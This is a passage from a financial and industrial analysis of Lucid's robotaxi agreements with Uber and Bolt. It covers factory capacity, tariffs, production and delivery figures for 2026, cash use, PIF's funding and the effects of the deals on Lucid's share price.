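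The Zagreb service shows that a driverless service can win approval in an EU country, but not that it can make money or grow to thousands of cars. Pony.ai works with both Bolt and Uber, so its experience in Croatia could help Bolt in Luxembourg. If Pony.ai's system is ready for several European cities before Nvidia's, Bolt may prefer to expand with Stellantis vans first and deploy the Lucids later.

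Waymo is testing in Munich before a planned German launch in late 2027, Claims Journal reports. It has much more driverless experience than Nuro or Bolt, but it too must adapt to European signs, junctions and driving habits. The market is also becoming crowded. According to Browning's headlines from the same week in September, Waymo had found an insurance partner in Allianz for its European launch, and Lyft was working with the Chinese company Baidu in London.

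None of these rivals has a large European fleet, so Bolt can still catch up. People in hundreds of European cities also already use its app, while Waymo would have to attract riders to its own app or share fares with another company. But by the time Bolt finishes collecting data in Madrid, some competitors may have a year or more of driverless operation in Europe. They could then show regulators results from European streets, which Bolt will not yet have for the Lucid.

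### Whether Lucid can serve both Uber and Bolt

Lucid also wants to bring Uber's robotaxis to Europe. Winterhoff said certain European countries were "high on the list" for the Gravity and that teams were already preparing, according to Stocktwits' *Lucid Eyes Rolling Out Gravity SUVs As Robotaxis On Uber In Europe*. He gave no date, because timing depends on approval in each market. Browning describes the Uber agreement as covering the United States, but O'Melveny (2026), the law firm that advised Lucid, describes the planned fleet as global. Lucid could therefore have cars on both Uber and Bolt, which are competitors, in the same city.

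That is not unusual for a supplier. Pony.ai and Nvidia both work with Uber and Bolt, and carmakers have long sold the same models to rival taxi and rental companies. Lucid would benefit from building more cars on one platform. The two programmes also use related Nvidia computers, so Lucid could use some of the same wiring, cooling and power supply in both.

The driving systems are a bigger difficulty because Lucid would need separate European approvals for a car with Nuro's system and one with Nvidia's. Each approval covers how the software and vehicle behave together. Lucid could use the same evidence about the brakes and steering in both applications, but it would need separate evidence about driving in traffic. Lucid is a small company that is already late with Midsize, and it would have to support two sets of engineers while both customers wanted their problems fixed first.

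The EU cap could also make Uber and Bolt compete for registrations, because it applies to each vehicle type, whoever buys the cars. A different driving system would probably not make the Midsize a separate type, so the two companies would have to share its 1,500 registrations a year. If Uber took 500 of them each year, Bolt would need 25 years to register 25,000 cars. Lucid could avoid this by supplying Gravitys to Uber in Europe and Midsize cars to Bolt, but Uber would then have the more expensive car in a market where the two companies compete on price.

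Uber has more influence over how Lucid resolves such conflicts, because it is a shareholder and has signed contracts. The redacted exclusivity clause in the Gravity agreement may give Uber further rights. Bolt will want assurances that Lucid won't put Uber's cars first or pass on information about Bolt's costs and cities. Separate teams and a written delivery schedule would address most of these concerns. Lucid can reasonably supply both companies, but Bolt would take a considerable risk by placing a large order without those protections.

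## Whether Lucid can build the vehicles

Lucid built 2,954 vehicles in the third quarter of 2026. Its Arizona factory could nominally build several times as many, but Lucid has cut a shift there because its cars were not selling. The company is about to open a larger factory in Saudi Arabia, but that factory has not yet built a car from scratch.

### Installed capacity, staffed capacity and output

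A factory's installed capacity is the number of vehicles its buildings and machines could produce in a year at full use. Its staffed capacity is the number the workers on its current shifts could produce. Its output is the number it actually produces, which falls below both when parts run short or the company has too many unsold cars.

Lucid's AMP-1 factory in Casa Grande makes the Air and the Gravity. Peter Rawlinson, then chief executive, told InsideEVs that its capacity would be 90,000 vehicles a year, assuming Lucid also built Midsize there. CleanTechnica (2026) mentions a theoretical capacity of 400,000, but Lucid would first have to expand AMP-1 and the facilities around it.

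AMP-2 is in King Abdullah Economic City, on the Red Sea coast near Jeddah. Lucid opened it in September 2023, but so far its workers only reassemble kits made at AMP-1. They can reassemble 5,000 cars a year, according to PIF's *Lucid Group makes history in Saudi Arabia*. These cars don't add to Lucid's production total because, since the start of 2026, the company has counted every vehicle that leaves Arizona as built, including the kits (Lambert, 2026, *Lucid (LCID) Q3 deliveries drop 7% as it slashes production by 38%*).

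Lucid is adding a complete factory at the same site. Faisal Sultan, Lucid's president for the Middle East, wrote in April that construction would finish by the end of 2026 and that the factory was designed to build about 150,000 vehicles a year (Sultan, 2026, *Lucid Expands AMP-2 and Hiring in Saudi Arabia*). Lucid plans to inaugurate it in early 2027. It could reach 150,000 a year in 2029, according to CleanTechnica.

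The number of vehicles Lucid has the staff to build can only be estimated, and the best guide is its output in the last quarter of 2025. Lucid had just added a second shift at its AMP-1 factory to "finish 2025 strong", according to ArenaEV's *Lucid Motors' production misses estimates as hopes ride on Gravity SUV*. In AllMind's *LCID Q4 2025 Earnings Call*, Marc Winterhoff says that Lucid nearly doubled production in 2025. It had built about 9,000 vehicles the year before, so the 2025 total was probably 17,000 to 18,000. The year-on-year comparison in Dnistran's *Lucid Production Plunges As The EV Maker Tries To Clear Inventory* (2026) implies that Lucid built about 9,950 of them in the first nine months, which leaves about 7,000 to 8,000 for the last quarter.

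That leaves 7,000 to 8,000 vehicles for the fourth quarter, a rate of about 30,000 a year on two shifts, so one shift could build about 15,000 a year. The estimate is rough, partly because Lucid reported the Saudi kits separately in 2025.

| | AMP-1, Arizona | AMP-2, Saudi Arabia |
|---|---|---|
| Builds now | Air and Gravity | Cars from Arizona kits |
| Due to build | Gravity robotaxi, possibly Midsize | Midsize |
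| Installed capacity per year | 90,000, by Rawlinson's figure | 5,000 from kits; about 150,000 more once the full factory is complete |
| Staffed capacity per year | About 15,000 on one shift (estimate) | Full production has not begun |
| Output, January to September 2026 | 13,228 | Already in the Arizona figure |

### Where the robotaxis would come from

Uber's Gravitys will come from AMP-1. Rawlinson expected to build Midsize in Arizona, but Lucid's plans have since changed. Electrek reported early in 2026 that production would begin in Saudi Arabia, and Benchmark's *There’s great transformation happening in Saudi Arabia* also places assembly there. InsideEVs' *Lucid Will Ramp Up European Deliveries Using Its Expanded Saudi Plant* predicted that both factories would make Midsize cars. Bolt's vehicles would most likely come from AMP-2. Uber's Midsize cars could come from either factory,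 but tariffs give Uber a strong reason to prefer Arizona.

In April 2025 the United States introduced a 25 percent tariff on imported cars, and has since agreed lower rates with some countries. At the full rate, the duty on a Midsize car with a declared value of $45,000 would be $11,250. Using the earlier example's assumptions, that adds about 6 cents to the cost of a paid mile, a third of what the fleet owner saves by choosing Midsize over the Gravity.

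The duty could be higher for a finished robotaxi. If Lucid fitted a $40,000 driving system in Saudi Arabia, the declared value might rise to $85,000 and the duty to $21,250, or about 12 cents a paid mile. Lucid could reduce the duty by importing the cars without the system and fitting it in Arizona. It could avoid the tariff on finished cars by building Uber's American vehicles in Arizona, but it would then have to pay for a second set of Midsize tooling.

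The European Union ordinarily charges a 10 percent duty on imported cars and has no free-trade agreement with Saudi Arabia. If built there, Bolt's 25,000 vehicles would incur about $110 million in duty at a declared value of $45,000 each, and nearly twice that if they were imported with the driving system installed. Cars built in Arizona might enter duty-free, because the EU promised in August 2025 to drop its duties on American industrial goods.

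So tariffs alone would favour Arizona for both customers. But AMP-2 will have a port nearby and new equipment designed for large volumes. PIF also has its own reasons to want the cars made in Saudi Arabia, where the government is trying to create a car industry.

Local-content rules matter less for now. Congress ended the federal tax credits for electric cars in September 2025, so American buyers no longer lose a subsidy by choosing a foreign-built one. In December 2025, the European Commission proposed limiting public support for company cars to vehicles made in the EU. If that became law, Bolt could not claim the support for a Lucid from either factory. The United States is also phasing in a ban on Chinese and Russian connectivity equipment and driving software in new cars, which limits where Lucid and Nuro can buy parts, wherever they assemble the vehicle.

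### Production and deliveries in 2026

Lucid built more cars than it could deliver in the first half of 2026, then cut production sharply.

| Quarter of 2026 | Built | Delivered | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 5,500 | 3,093 | +2,407 |
| Second | 4,774 | 3,953 | +821 |
| Third | 2,954 | 3,806 | −852 |
| **Nine months** | **13,228** | **10,852** | **+2,376** |

A fault in a supplier's second-row seats caused part of the first-quarter surplus, because AMP-1 kept building cars that Lucid could not deliver. Lambert reports that the fault held up Gravity deliveries for 29 days, and Dnistran links the delay to a recall over the seat-belt anchors.

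The seats do not explain the whole surplus. Even if every car delivered that quarter was a Gravity, and Lucid made all the deliveries in the 61 days without a stoppage, another 29 days at the same rate would have added about 1,470 deliveries, well short of the surplus of 2,407. Lucid could also have delivered the delayed cars in the second quarter, but production exceeded deliveries again. Some of the difference was probably cars on their way to Saudi Arabia or Europe, but weak demand must explain much of it. Second-quarter deliveries also missed Wall Street's forecast of 4,618, according to *Lucid misses Q2 delivery estimates with 3,953 vehicles* (Alvarez, 2026).

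By May, Lucid was acknowledging that it had too much inventory. Stocktwits' *LCID Tumbles On Suspended Outlook And Elevated Inventory Alarm* reported that the company's inventory had risen from $1.1 billion to about $1.47 billion in three months. That increase is more than $150,000 for each extra car, so it must also include parts and unfinished vehicles.

On 5 May Lucid suspended its target of building 25,000 to 27,000 vehicles in 2026. Carscoops noted that it had reaffirmed the target only a month earlier. Finance chief Taoufiq Boussaid called the suspension a governance matter, since Silvio Napoli was about to take over as chief executive. The stock was reason enough to drop the target, though a new chief executive may well want to set his own. To reach even 25,000 now, Lucid would have to build 11,772 vehicles in the fourth quarter, four times its third-quarter output.

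In June Lucid ended AMP-1's second shift and laid off 18 percent of its staff. It had already cut 12 percent in February, though GearCrushers reported that the earlier cuts spared manufacturing jobs. If Lucid hired nobody in between, the two rounds together cut its workforce by 28 percent.

The cuts reduced inventory. In the third quarter, Lucid delivered more cars than it built for the first time in 2026. At that rate, it would need about eight more months to clear the surplus from the first half of the year. But production fell steeply. Lambert calculates that it was down about 40 percent from a year earlier when both quarters include the Saudi kits, compared with 24 percent in the published figures.

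### Napoli's reset and the missing cars

In August, Napoli presented the lower output as part of an operational reset. According to IndustryWeek's *Lucid Eyes Massive Cost Cuts, Operational Reset*, he was reviewing every major investment and had narrowed Lucid's long-term priorities to four: cutting costs, the robotaxi work with Uber and Nuro, increasing production at AMP-2, and Midsize. The two programmes that matter most to Uber and Bolt therefore remain priorities, as does the factory that Midsize needs.

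Napoli told investors that the company's problems were "operational in nature, and we are fixing them". As an example, he said in November that as recently as the summer Lucid "did not even know where cars were". The company took up to two weeks to find and deliver a car a customer had ordered, and some buyers gave up, according to AutoSpies' *Lucid CEO Admits That It Was So Disorganized* (2026). Dent (2026), in *Lucid CEO says the company didn't know where its own cars were*, called this an "interesting excuse" for the third-quarter results.

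Some of the unsold cars had willing buyers. But two-week delays can hardly account for thousands of unsold cars, and Lucid would not have cut a shift if it only needed better tracking.

Fleet customers would suffer less from this failure, because Lucid would send Uber's cars in batches to a few known depots and wouldn't need to match each one to a household's choice of paint and trim. Uber will still care about the underlying weakness, because its contract depends on timely delivery and a robotaxi needs a record of every sensor, computer and software version on board. Lucid lost whole cars in the summer of 2026, so it has to show that it can keep such records.

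### How long 60,000 vehicles would take

In the first nine months of 2026, Lucid built vehicles at a rate of about 17,600 a year. At that rate, building 60,000 robotaxis would take 3.4 years, even if Lucid made no cars for private buyers. At the third-quarter rate of about 11,800 a year, it would take just over five years.

But Uber and Bolt do not want all the vehicles at once. The next table spreads each order evenly over its likely delivery period. Bolt has given no delivery dates, so its row uses an assumed period of 2029 through 2035.

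| Vehicles | Number | Period | Average per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uber, Gravity | 10,000 | Late 2026 to late 2032 | 1,700 |
| Uber, Midsize | 25,000 | Late 2028 to late 2034 | 4,200 |
| Bolt, Midsize | 25,000 | 2029 to 2035 | 3,600 |

From 2029 to 2032, when all three overlap, Lucid would have to build about 9,400 robotaxis a year. That is 80 percent of its third-quarter pace, but less than a third of the rate AMP-1 probably reached on two shifts at the end of 2025. The real schedule will be less even, because both customers will probably start slowly and order more later, and Europe's registration cap could limit Bolt.

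These calculations show how much Lucid has to increase production. Its current output isn't the most it can build, because the company cut production to match demand and reduce inventory, according to 24/7 Wall St. Lucid could restore the second shift at AMP-1 without a new building, though it would have to hire and train workers again. AMP-2 has not yet produced any cars of its own.

Uber and Bolt together would take about 7,700 Midsize vehicles a year, or 5 percent of AMP-2's planned capacity. Lucid needs private buyers for most of the rest, but InsideEVs put its European sales at a few hundred cars across 15 countries when it reported on the Saudi expansion. If the ordinary Midsize sold badly, Lucid would have to spread the factory's cost over few cars. It might then stop making the model, and Uber's order depends on the ordinary car staying in production.

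### What the Gravity's first year showed

Lucid's most recent attempt to increase production of a new model, the Gravity, had mixed results. Fortune (2025) reported that the first Gravitys from the production line went to employees, friends and family around the turn of 2025. Ten months later, Winterhoff admitted that the company was "not where we want to be". He mainly blamed a small number of suppliers that could not increase their output as planned (Hogan, 2025, *The Lucid Gravity Launch Got Off To A Rough Start*).

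Three wider shortages made this worse:

- In the second quarter of 2025 magnets ran short. The ones Lucid could get did not work with the Gravity's drive units for North America, so AMP-1 temporarily switched to a different version for export to Saudi Arabia. The longer journey then delayed deliveries.
- A fire at an aluminium supplier's plant stopped production at other carmakers. Lucid limited the damage.
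- Chips then became scarce across the industry, and Lucid was still dealing with that shortage in November.

Even so, production grew quickly at the end of the year. In MarketBeat's *Lucid Group Q3 2025 Earnings Call Transcript* (2025), Lucid expected the Gravity to make up most of its fourth-quarter output. If it did, AMP-1 built at least 3,500 Gravitys in those three months, a rate of 14,000 a year. At that rate, Lucid could build all 10,000 of Uber's Gravitys in under nine months, although the ones it has built so far did not include the driving system.

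The Gravity took most of a year to reach high volume, in an established factory with experienced workers. If the Midsize launched in the second half of 2027 and followed the same pattern, it would reach high volume in the second half of 2028. Lucid is due to start the robotaxi version just after that, which leaves almost no room for another delay.

Midsize could easily take longer, because the platform, the factory and much of the workforce will be new. Sultan writes that Saudi engineers work alongside colleagues from Arizona and California and that some trainees spend time at Lucid's American sites. The car also has fewer parts than the Gravity. Both should help, but kit assembly gives the Saudi staff little practice in stamping, welding and painting.

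### What could slow the next increase

Suppliers are the most likely cause of trouble, since they delayed the Gravity in 2025 and stopped its deliveries in 2026. A carmaker can't finish a car if even one part, such as a seat, is missing. Lucid is also a small customer with a record of changing its plans. Suppliers that prepared for 25,000 vehicles in 2026 have received far smaller orders, and may ask for firm commitments or advance payment before investing in parts for Midsize. Uber's minimum purchase could help Lucid persuade them to invest, as long as they accept that the order has conditions.

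Money for tooling is a second constraint, because Lucid's cash is expected to last only into the fourth quarter of 2027, soon after the planned launch.

Quality problems could slow production even if Lucid has all the parts and tools it needs. In August Napoli promised to hold Midsize back until it had passed all of Lucid's process and quality checks, according to IndustryWeek. If he keeps to this, any serious fault will delay the launch. Fleet owners would still be better off with a delay, because a fault common to all their cars could ground the whole service. According to an InsideEVs headline, Lucid recalled 27,185 Airs over a fire risk and told owners to park them outside. A private owner can do that for a few weeks, but a robotaxi operator with hundreds of cars charging side by side in a depot would have to move or idle them all.

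Lucid also has to install the self-driving system without delaying other cars on the line. In May it still planned to start building the autonomous Gravity in the fourth quarter of 2026, according to GearCrushers. Assuming a single 40-hour shift each week, the third-quarter pace was one finished car about every ten and a half minutes. Any station that takes longer than that delays every car behind it. Mounting and wiring lidar, radar, cameras and a computer, then aligning the sensors, could plausibly take much longer.

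Gravity volumes are low enough for Lucid to do some of this work beside the production line. Uber's average of about 1,700 Gravitys a year is roughly 33 a week, or one every 72 minutes of a single shift. One extra bay could keep up if each car spent no more than 72 minutes in it, and two bays would allow nearly two and a half hours per car. The Midsize programmes would need about five times that capacity, and Lucid would have to fit and test two different driving systems.

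## Lucid's finances and the reaction of investors

Lucid used about $3.95 billion of cash in the first nine months of 2026, nearly four times its revenue of $1.04 billion. At retail prices, the Uber and Bolt deals would bring in about $3.3 billion over roughly nine years, but Bolt has not ordered anything. Lucid therefore depends on PIF's money to bring Midsize to market and for some time after that.

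### Results by quarter

| 2026 | First quarter | Second quarter | Third quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $282.5 million | $405.3 million | $350.3 million |
| Gross margin | −110% | −105% | About −65% to −80% (estimate) |
| Net loss | $1.03 billion | $1.03 billion | About $0.9 billion (estimate) |
| Adjusted loss per share | $2.82 | $2.78 | $2.30 |
| Free cash flow | −$1.44 billion | −$1.48 billion | −$1.04 billion |

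Gross margin is the share of revenue left after the cost of making and delivering the cars. Free cash flow is the cash from running the business minus spending on factories and equipment. The adjusted loss leaves out share-based pay, redundancy costs and several charges linked to PIF's preferred stock.

FinancialContent's *Lucid (NASDAQ:LCID) misses Q3 2026 revenue estimates* (2026) gives a third-quarter operating margin of −245 percent, which implies an operating loss of about $858 million. Lucid spent $622 million on research, sales and administration in the second quarter. If it spent $580 million to $622 million in the third, allowing for June's layoffs, it lost roughly $236 million to $278 million on the cars. If interest and similar costs stayed at the second quarter's level, the net loss was about $0.9 billion.

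A gross margin of −105 percent means that Lucid spent more than two dollars for each dollar of sales. In the second quarter, its revenue was about $102,500 per delivered vehicle and its cost of revenue about $210,500. The cost figure is higher than the cost of parts and labour in a Gravity because it also includes factory costs that Lucid has to pay however few cars it builds, and presumably large write-downs.

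A company writes down a car or a part when it expects to sell it for less than it cost. Lucid wrote down $228 million of inventory and purchase commitments in the first quarter and another $299 million in the second. In both quarters, the write-downs equaled more than two thirds of the gross loss. Recording a write-down uses no cash, but Lucid had already spent the money or promised it to suppliers. The write-downs will shrink if Lucid stops building cars it can't sell at a good price.

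Lucid's second-quarter revenue also looks better than the cash it collected. Almost a quarter of the revenue, $96 million, came from a related party, a customer with close ties to Lucid. This customer was already buying cars before Uber invested, so it is probably the Saudi government or a company that PIF controls. Without this customer, revenue would have grown 35 percent from a year earlier instead of 56 percent. The customer's unpaid bills rose by $91 million that quarter, which suggests that Lucid had collected very little of the $96 million by the end of June.

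### How Lucid cut its cash use by 30 percent

The headline of Lucid's third-quarter release reported a 30 percent fall in cash use (Lucid, 2026). That fall is measured against the second quarter, the worst of the year. Cash use was still about 9 percent higher than in the third quarter of 2025, when, according to FinancialContent, Lucid used $955.5 million.

Lucid's cash use fell by $436 million, partly because its losses shrank. Adjusted EBITDA, which is profit before interest, tax, depreciation and some other items, improved by $175 million, from −$901 million to −$726 million. That equals about 40 percent of the fall in cash use, and smaller write-downs may explain some of the $175 million. The rest of the fall must have come mostly from selling cars already in stock, changes in what Lucid owed and was owed, and lower spending on factories.

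Those savings are harder to repeat. When Silvio Napoli announced his plan to save $1.4 billion of cash in 2026, Lucid divided it roughly as follows:

- $600 million to $800 million from lower inventory
- $500 million from lower capital expenditure
- $200 million from lower operating expenses.

Selling surplus cars raises cash for Lucid only once. Some of its savings on equipment may also be temporary, because Midsize is a year late but still needs its tooling. June's layoffs should bring lasting savings of $158 million a year, but that is less than 4 percent of Lucid's annual cash use at the third-quarter rate.

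The plan had saved $800 million by the end of September, according to *لوسيد" تخفض استهلاكها النقدي 30 % وتزيد سيولتها 1.75 مليار دولار* (2026) in the Saudi business newspaper الاقتصادية. That leaves $600 million to save in the last quarter. Alexander De Bock, who replaced Taoufiq Boussaid as chief financial officer in August, has to do this with a partly new finance team.

### The April raise

On 14 April 2026, the day it announced Uber's larger order, Lucid also announced that it would raise about $1.05 billion from three sources:

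- An affiliate of PIF paid $550 million for convertible preferred stock. Its holder ranks ahead of ordinary shareholders and may later exchange it for ordinary shares.
- Investors bought $300 million of ordinary shares in a public offering, of which Lucid received $292.5 million after the underwriters' discount.
- Uber bought $200 million of ordinary shares.

The timing probably helped, because new shares are easier to sell when a large customer has just raised its order and invested in the company. But Uber's $200 million was a small part of what Lucid needed, and would last less than three weeks at the third-quarter rate.

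PIF also raised the limit on its delayed-draw term loan to Lucid by $500 million in April. Lucid can draw on this loan when it needs cash, and has relied on it heavily since.

| Date in 2026 | What happened | Credit left |
|---|---|---|
| April | PIF raised the limit by $500 million and Lucid drew $500 million | About $2.0 billion |
| July | Lucid drew $800 million | About $1.2 billion |
| 24 August | Lucid drew $400 million | About $800 million |
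| November | PIF raised the limit by $1.75 billion | About $2.55 billion, if Lucid drew nothing in between |

By late August Lucid owed $1.7 billion on this loan. It had little choice but to make the two summer draws, because at the end of June it held $761 million in cash and short-term investments, less than it used in the next three months.

Lucid pays PIF a fee of only 0.5 percent a year on the unused part of the loan, or about $13 million on $2.55 billion. It pays interest on what it draws, and will eventually have to repay that money or persuade PIF to extend the loan.

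In 2026 PIF has put up or promised $2.8 billion: $550 million for the preferred stock and $2.25 billion in extra credit. That is 14 times what Uber invested in the same period. PIF's funding keeps Lucid running, while Uber's investment matters as a sign of a customer's confidence.

### Whether the money lasts until Midsize

الاقتصادية reports that Lucid had about $2 billion in liquidity (cash, investments and credit it could still draw) at the end of September, and that PIF's extra $1.75 billion brings the total to $3.75 billion. Up to $2.55 billion of that, about two thirds, is money Lucid would have to borrow from PIF.

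Lucid expects the total to last into the fourth quarter of 2027. If it kept using $1.04 billion a quarter, as it did in the third quarter of 2026, the money would run out in late August 2027. At the second quarter's rate, it would last only until May. To make the money last until October, Lucid has to use less than about $940 million a quarter on average, 10 percent less than in the third quarter.

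That is achievable, but Lucid plans to start producing Midsize in the second half of 2027, and carmakers usually use more cash just before and after a launch. They pay for the last of the tooling, hire and train workers, and buy parts for thousands of cars before the first customers pay. The Gravity took most of a year to reach high volume. If Midsize took as long, it would still be using cash well after Lucid's present money had run out.

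24/7 Wall St. describes Lucid's funding as enough to reach the Midsize launch, but notes that it runs out soon after the planned date. A July launch would leave Lucid with a few months of funding, but if the launch slipped to December, the money might run out first.

At the end of June, Lucid also had $707 million of debt due within a year, including $503 million owed to a related party. Its forecast presumably assumes that the lenders will renew at least some of this debt.

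Lucid will probably have to deal with the problem well before the autumn. American accounting rules require managers to judge, whenever they issue accounts, whether the company can pay its debts over the following year. Lucid should issue its 2026 accounts in early 2027, so that judgement will cover the period to early 2028. If Lucid has neither more funding nor a convincing plan to spend less when it issues those accounts, it will have to warn investors of substantial doubt about its survival.

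PIF is likely to provide the money. For years it has paid for most of Lucid, which owns the Saudi factory, and it would gain little by letting the company fail months before its main product arrives. In August Turqi Alnowaiser, Lucid's chairman, said the board "stands firmly behind" Napoli's actions. Still, neither Uber nor Bolt has any control over PIF's decision, and both need Lucid to survive until at least the mid-2030s to receive all their cars.

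### What the funding costs ordinary shareholders

Dilution happens when a company issues new shares and each existing share becomes a smaller part of the whole. Lucid's ordinary shares grew 20 percent in number, from 327.4 million at the start of 2026 to 394.1 million at the end of June. Someone who owned 1 percent of the company in January and bought no more owned 0.83 percent six months later. Uber's April purchase accounts for 24 million of the 67 million new shares.

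A company receives cash when it issues shares, so each existing share doesn't necessarily lose value. Existing owners can benefit if investors pay a fair price and the company invests the money well. Lucid has used most of the money it raised to cover losses, so its existing owners now hold a smaller part of a company that has gained little from the cash.

The preferred stock may cost ordinary shareholders more. PIF's affiliate holds three series of it. As of June, if Lucid were bought or wound up, PIF would be entitled to about $3.07 billion on these shares before ordinary shareholders received anything. The claim grows over time, and on the two older series it rose by $203 million in the first half of 2026, although PIF put no new money into them.

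Lucid's loss per share is larger than the adjusted figure because Lucid deducts the growth in the value of its preferred stock from the results that belong to ordinary shareholders. 24/7 Wall St. puts the full third-quarter loss at $2.74 a share, 44 cents more than the adjusted loss.

Shareholders' equity, the book value left for ordinary shareholders, fell from $717 million at the start of the year to −$1.06 billion in June and −$2.1 billion in September. In June, Lucid's books still showed more assets ($7.70 billion) than liabilities ($5.85 billion). Equity was negative because it also excludes the preferred stock, then $2.91 billion. The negative figure doesn't mean that Lucid can't pay its bills, but it does show how little of the company's book value is left for ordinary shareholders, including Uber, after PIF's claims.

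### What the deals could bring in

Lucid's revenue from the deals depends mainly on the price of each vehicle, which Lucid has redacted for the Gravity and not announced for Midsize. The table uses three sets of prices:

- a 20 percent fleet discount on the retail starting price
- the retail starting price itself, taking $50,000 for Midsize
- the retail starting price plus $40,000 for a driving system, in case Lucid buys the sensors and computers and charges the customer for them.

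| | Fleet discount | Retail price | Retail price plus driving system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gravity, each | $65,400 | $81,750 | $121,750 |
| Midsize, each | $40,000 | $50,000 | $90,000 |
| Uber, 10,000 Gravitys | $0.65 billion | $0.82 billion | $1.22 billion |
| Uber, 25,000 Midsize | $1.00 billion | $1.25 billion | $2.25 billion |
| Bolt, 25,000 Midsize (no order) | $1.00 billion | $1.25 billion | $2.25 billion |
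| **Total** | **$2.65 billion** | **$3.32 billion** | **$5.72 billion** |
| Average per year, 2029 to 2032 | $0.42 billion | $0.52 billion | $0.90 billion |
| The same without Bolt | $0.28 billion | $0.34 billion | $0.58 billion |

The yearly averages cover the period when all three groups of deliveries would overlap, assuming Bolt takes its cars evenly from 2029 to 2035. Until late 2028 Lucid would deliver only Gravitys, which would bring in about $110 million to $200 million a year if delivered evenly. At the retail price they would bring in $136 million a year, or about 10 percent of Lucid's annual revenue at its 2026 pace.

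The highest figures are the least useful to Lucid. If Lucid buys a driving system for $40,000 and charges the customer the same amount, its revenue rises without adding any profit. It may even need more cash, because it has to pay for the parts before the customer pays.

In May, Boussaid said the company's partnerships "enhance long-term revenue visibility". Uber's order gives Lucid a better idea of its sales in the early 2030s than private buyers alone would, but it will not help much in 2027, when Lucid will need cash most.

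### Why revenue alone does not help

Lucid sold more cars in the second quarter of 2026 than in the first, but its gross loss grew by $115 million because revenue rose by $123 million and cost of revenue by $238 million. Larger write-downs explain $71 million of the extra cost, but the other costs still rose by more than revenue.

Whether a fleet order helps Lucid's finances depends on the cost of building each additional car, including parts, labour, shipping and warranty repairs. If a Midsize robotaxi sells for $50,000 without its driving system and each additional car costs $45,000, an order for 25,000 would contribute $125 million towards the factory and other fixed costs. If each car costs $55,000 instead, the same order would add $125 million to Lucid's losses.

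Lucid can therefore sell a car below its average cost and still gain, as long as the price exceeds the cost of making that additional car. This is the strongest financial argument for the robotaxi deals, because the extra sales would help pay AMP-2's fixed costs. Lucid's published results do not show the cost of making one more Gravity or Midsize car. If Midsize unit costs prove to be up to 70 percent lower, as Lucid claims, the second order would be profitable, but Lucid has not yet built the car in volume.

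Even good margins on these orders would not pay for the rest of the company. At the third-quarter rate, Lucid uses $4.16 billion in cash a year. In a year when all the orders overlap, it would deliver roughly 9,400 robotaxis and would have to earn more than $440,000 on each to cover that amount. One year's cash use equals about $69,000 for each of the 60,000 vehicles in the orders, more than the starting price of a Midsize car. At a more realistic margin of 20 percent on the retail price, both deals together would earn $664 million, enough to cover about eight weeks of cash use.

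Lucid used $2.4 billion in cash to run its business in the first half of 2026 and spent another $507 million on property and equipment, partly for its AMP-2 factory. Its cash use should fall when it finishes the factory, but only much larger sales to private buyers, at a profit, could cover the $2.4 billion shortfall.

### The share price after each deal

Lucid's shares rose more than 13 percent before trading opened on 14 April, when the company announced the enlarged Uber order. They rose 5.5 percent before the market opened on 17 September, the day of the Bolt announcement. Neither gain lasted, and on 30 October the shares fell to $3.02, their lowest price in a year. They had traded near $20 about a year earlier, according to 24/7 Wall St.

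| Date in 2026 | Share price | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 14 April | Up more than 13% before trading | Larger Uber order, new chief executive and $1.05 billion raise |
| 17 September | Up 5.5% before trading | Bolt plan |
| 6 October | $4.16 | Shortly after third-quarter deliveries |
| 16 October | Down 9.6% to $3.17 during trading | None identified |
| 22 October | Up 10.5% to $3.49 during trading | The day after Bolt chose Nvidia's software |
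| 30 October | $3.02 | New 12-month low |
| 4 November | Up 12.2% to $3.46 during trading | None identified |
| 9 November | Down 3.4% to $3.45 after trading | Third-quarter results |

Share prices before the market opens are a poor guide to what investors think, because few shares trade then. The April announcement also included a permanent chief executive and another $1.05 billion, which would probably have lifted the shares even without the Uber order, and a sale of new shares, which would normally lower their price.

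The prices that investors paid in April are better evidence. Uber paid $8.32 a share. Lucid issued at most 39.9 million other shares in the second quarter, so buyers in the $300 million public offering must have paid at least $7.50. Investors thus put in new money at two and a half times the October low after learning of the larger order.

The reaction to Bolt is harder to distinguish from the share's ordinary movements. Lucid's shares moved by about 10 percent or more on three days in October and early November, and 24/7 Wall St. found no confirmed reason for the largest move. The rise on 22 October could be a response to Bolt's choice of software, but a share that swings this much can rise 10 percent without any news, and a gain of 5.5 percent is small by comparison.

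The 5.5 percent rise was also small in dollar terms, worth about $90 million at the early October price. To justify it, investors would need to expect a profit of only $3,600 on each of Bolt's 25,000 vehicles, before discounting for the wait until 2029 or later. Investors seem, sensibly, to have treated the plan as a possibility rather than an order.

### Why the shares fell after the deals

Lucid's shares fell $5.30, or 64 percent, from the price Uber paid in April to the low in October. Lucid's losses explain this fall better than the deals do. The loss for ordinary shareholders was $3.30 a share in the second quarter and $2.74 in the third, a total of $6.04, which is more than the fall in the share price. A share price doesn't follow book losses one for one, but losses this large mean Lucid will need more money, on terms that ordinary shareholders may not like.

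Over the same period, Lucid also suspended its production target, cut a shift in Arizona, reported weak deliveries and postponed Midsize. The postponement made the Uber order less valuable, because most of the order is for Midsize cars.

Dilution probably did less direct damage. Uber and the public investors paid about the market price in April, so the new cash made up for the new shares at the time. The prospect of further share sales may have hurt more, because investors who expect them have a good reason to sell first. To raise $1 billion at $3.02 a share, Lucid would have to issue 331 million shares, which would increase the total by 84 percent.

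In November, PIF chose to lend the money instead of buying shares, which spared ordinary shareholders this outcome for now. The share price still fell 3.4 percent after the results, perhaps because revenue missed forecasts or because investors had already assumed that PIF would pay.

### What Uber's shares are worth

Uber owns about 37.8 million Lucid shares, or 9.6 percent of the ordinary shares outstanding in June. Uber paid $500 million for them, but at $3.02 a share they were worth about $114 million.

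| Purchase | Shares | Price per share | Paid | Value at $3.02 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | About 13.8 million | About $21.80 | $300 million | About $42 million |
| April 2026 | 24.0 million | $8.32 | $200 million | About $73 million |
| **Total** | **37.8 million** | **$13.23 on average** | **$500 million** | **$114 million** |

The September 2025 price is adjusted for Lucid's reverse split, which combined every ten shares into one a few days before the purchase closed or soon after the contract. Uber has lost $386 million on paper. At $3.45, the price after the November results, its Lucid shares would be worth about $130 million.

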